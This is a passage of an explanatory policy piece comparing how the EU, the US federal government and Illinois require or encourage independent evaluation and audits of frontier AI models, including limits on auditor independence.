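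The European Union relies less on companies' voluntary cooperation. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. Exceptions include models similar to one already shown to be safe and companies that look for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's binding AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026.

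American federal AI policy still relies mostly on voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed with the White House in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. OpenAI presented its embedded assessors partly as a way to meet that commitment. The accord may have sped up the arrangement, but a company can satisfy a loosely worded promise and still control the scope of the assessment.

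Illinois has gone further than the federal government. In July 2026 it became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because the law requires the audits, a company can't cancel them after a bad year. The requirement doesn't by itself make the auditor independent, because an auditor whom the company chooses and pays can still lose a valuable client by being too strict. The law also won't give AISI or CAISI the access they now have to request, because an audit of a company's safety practices is different from a test of how well its model can attack a network.
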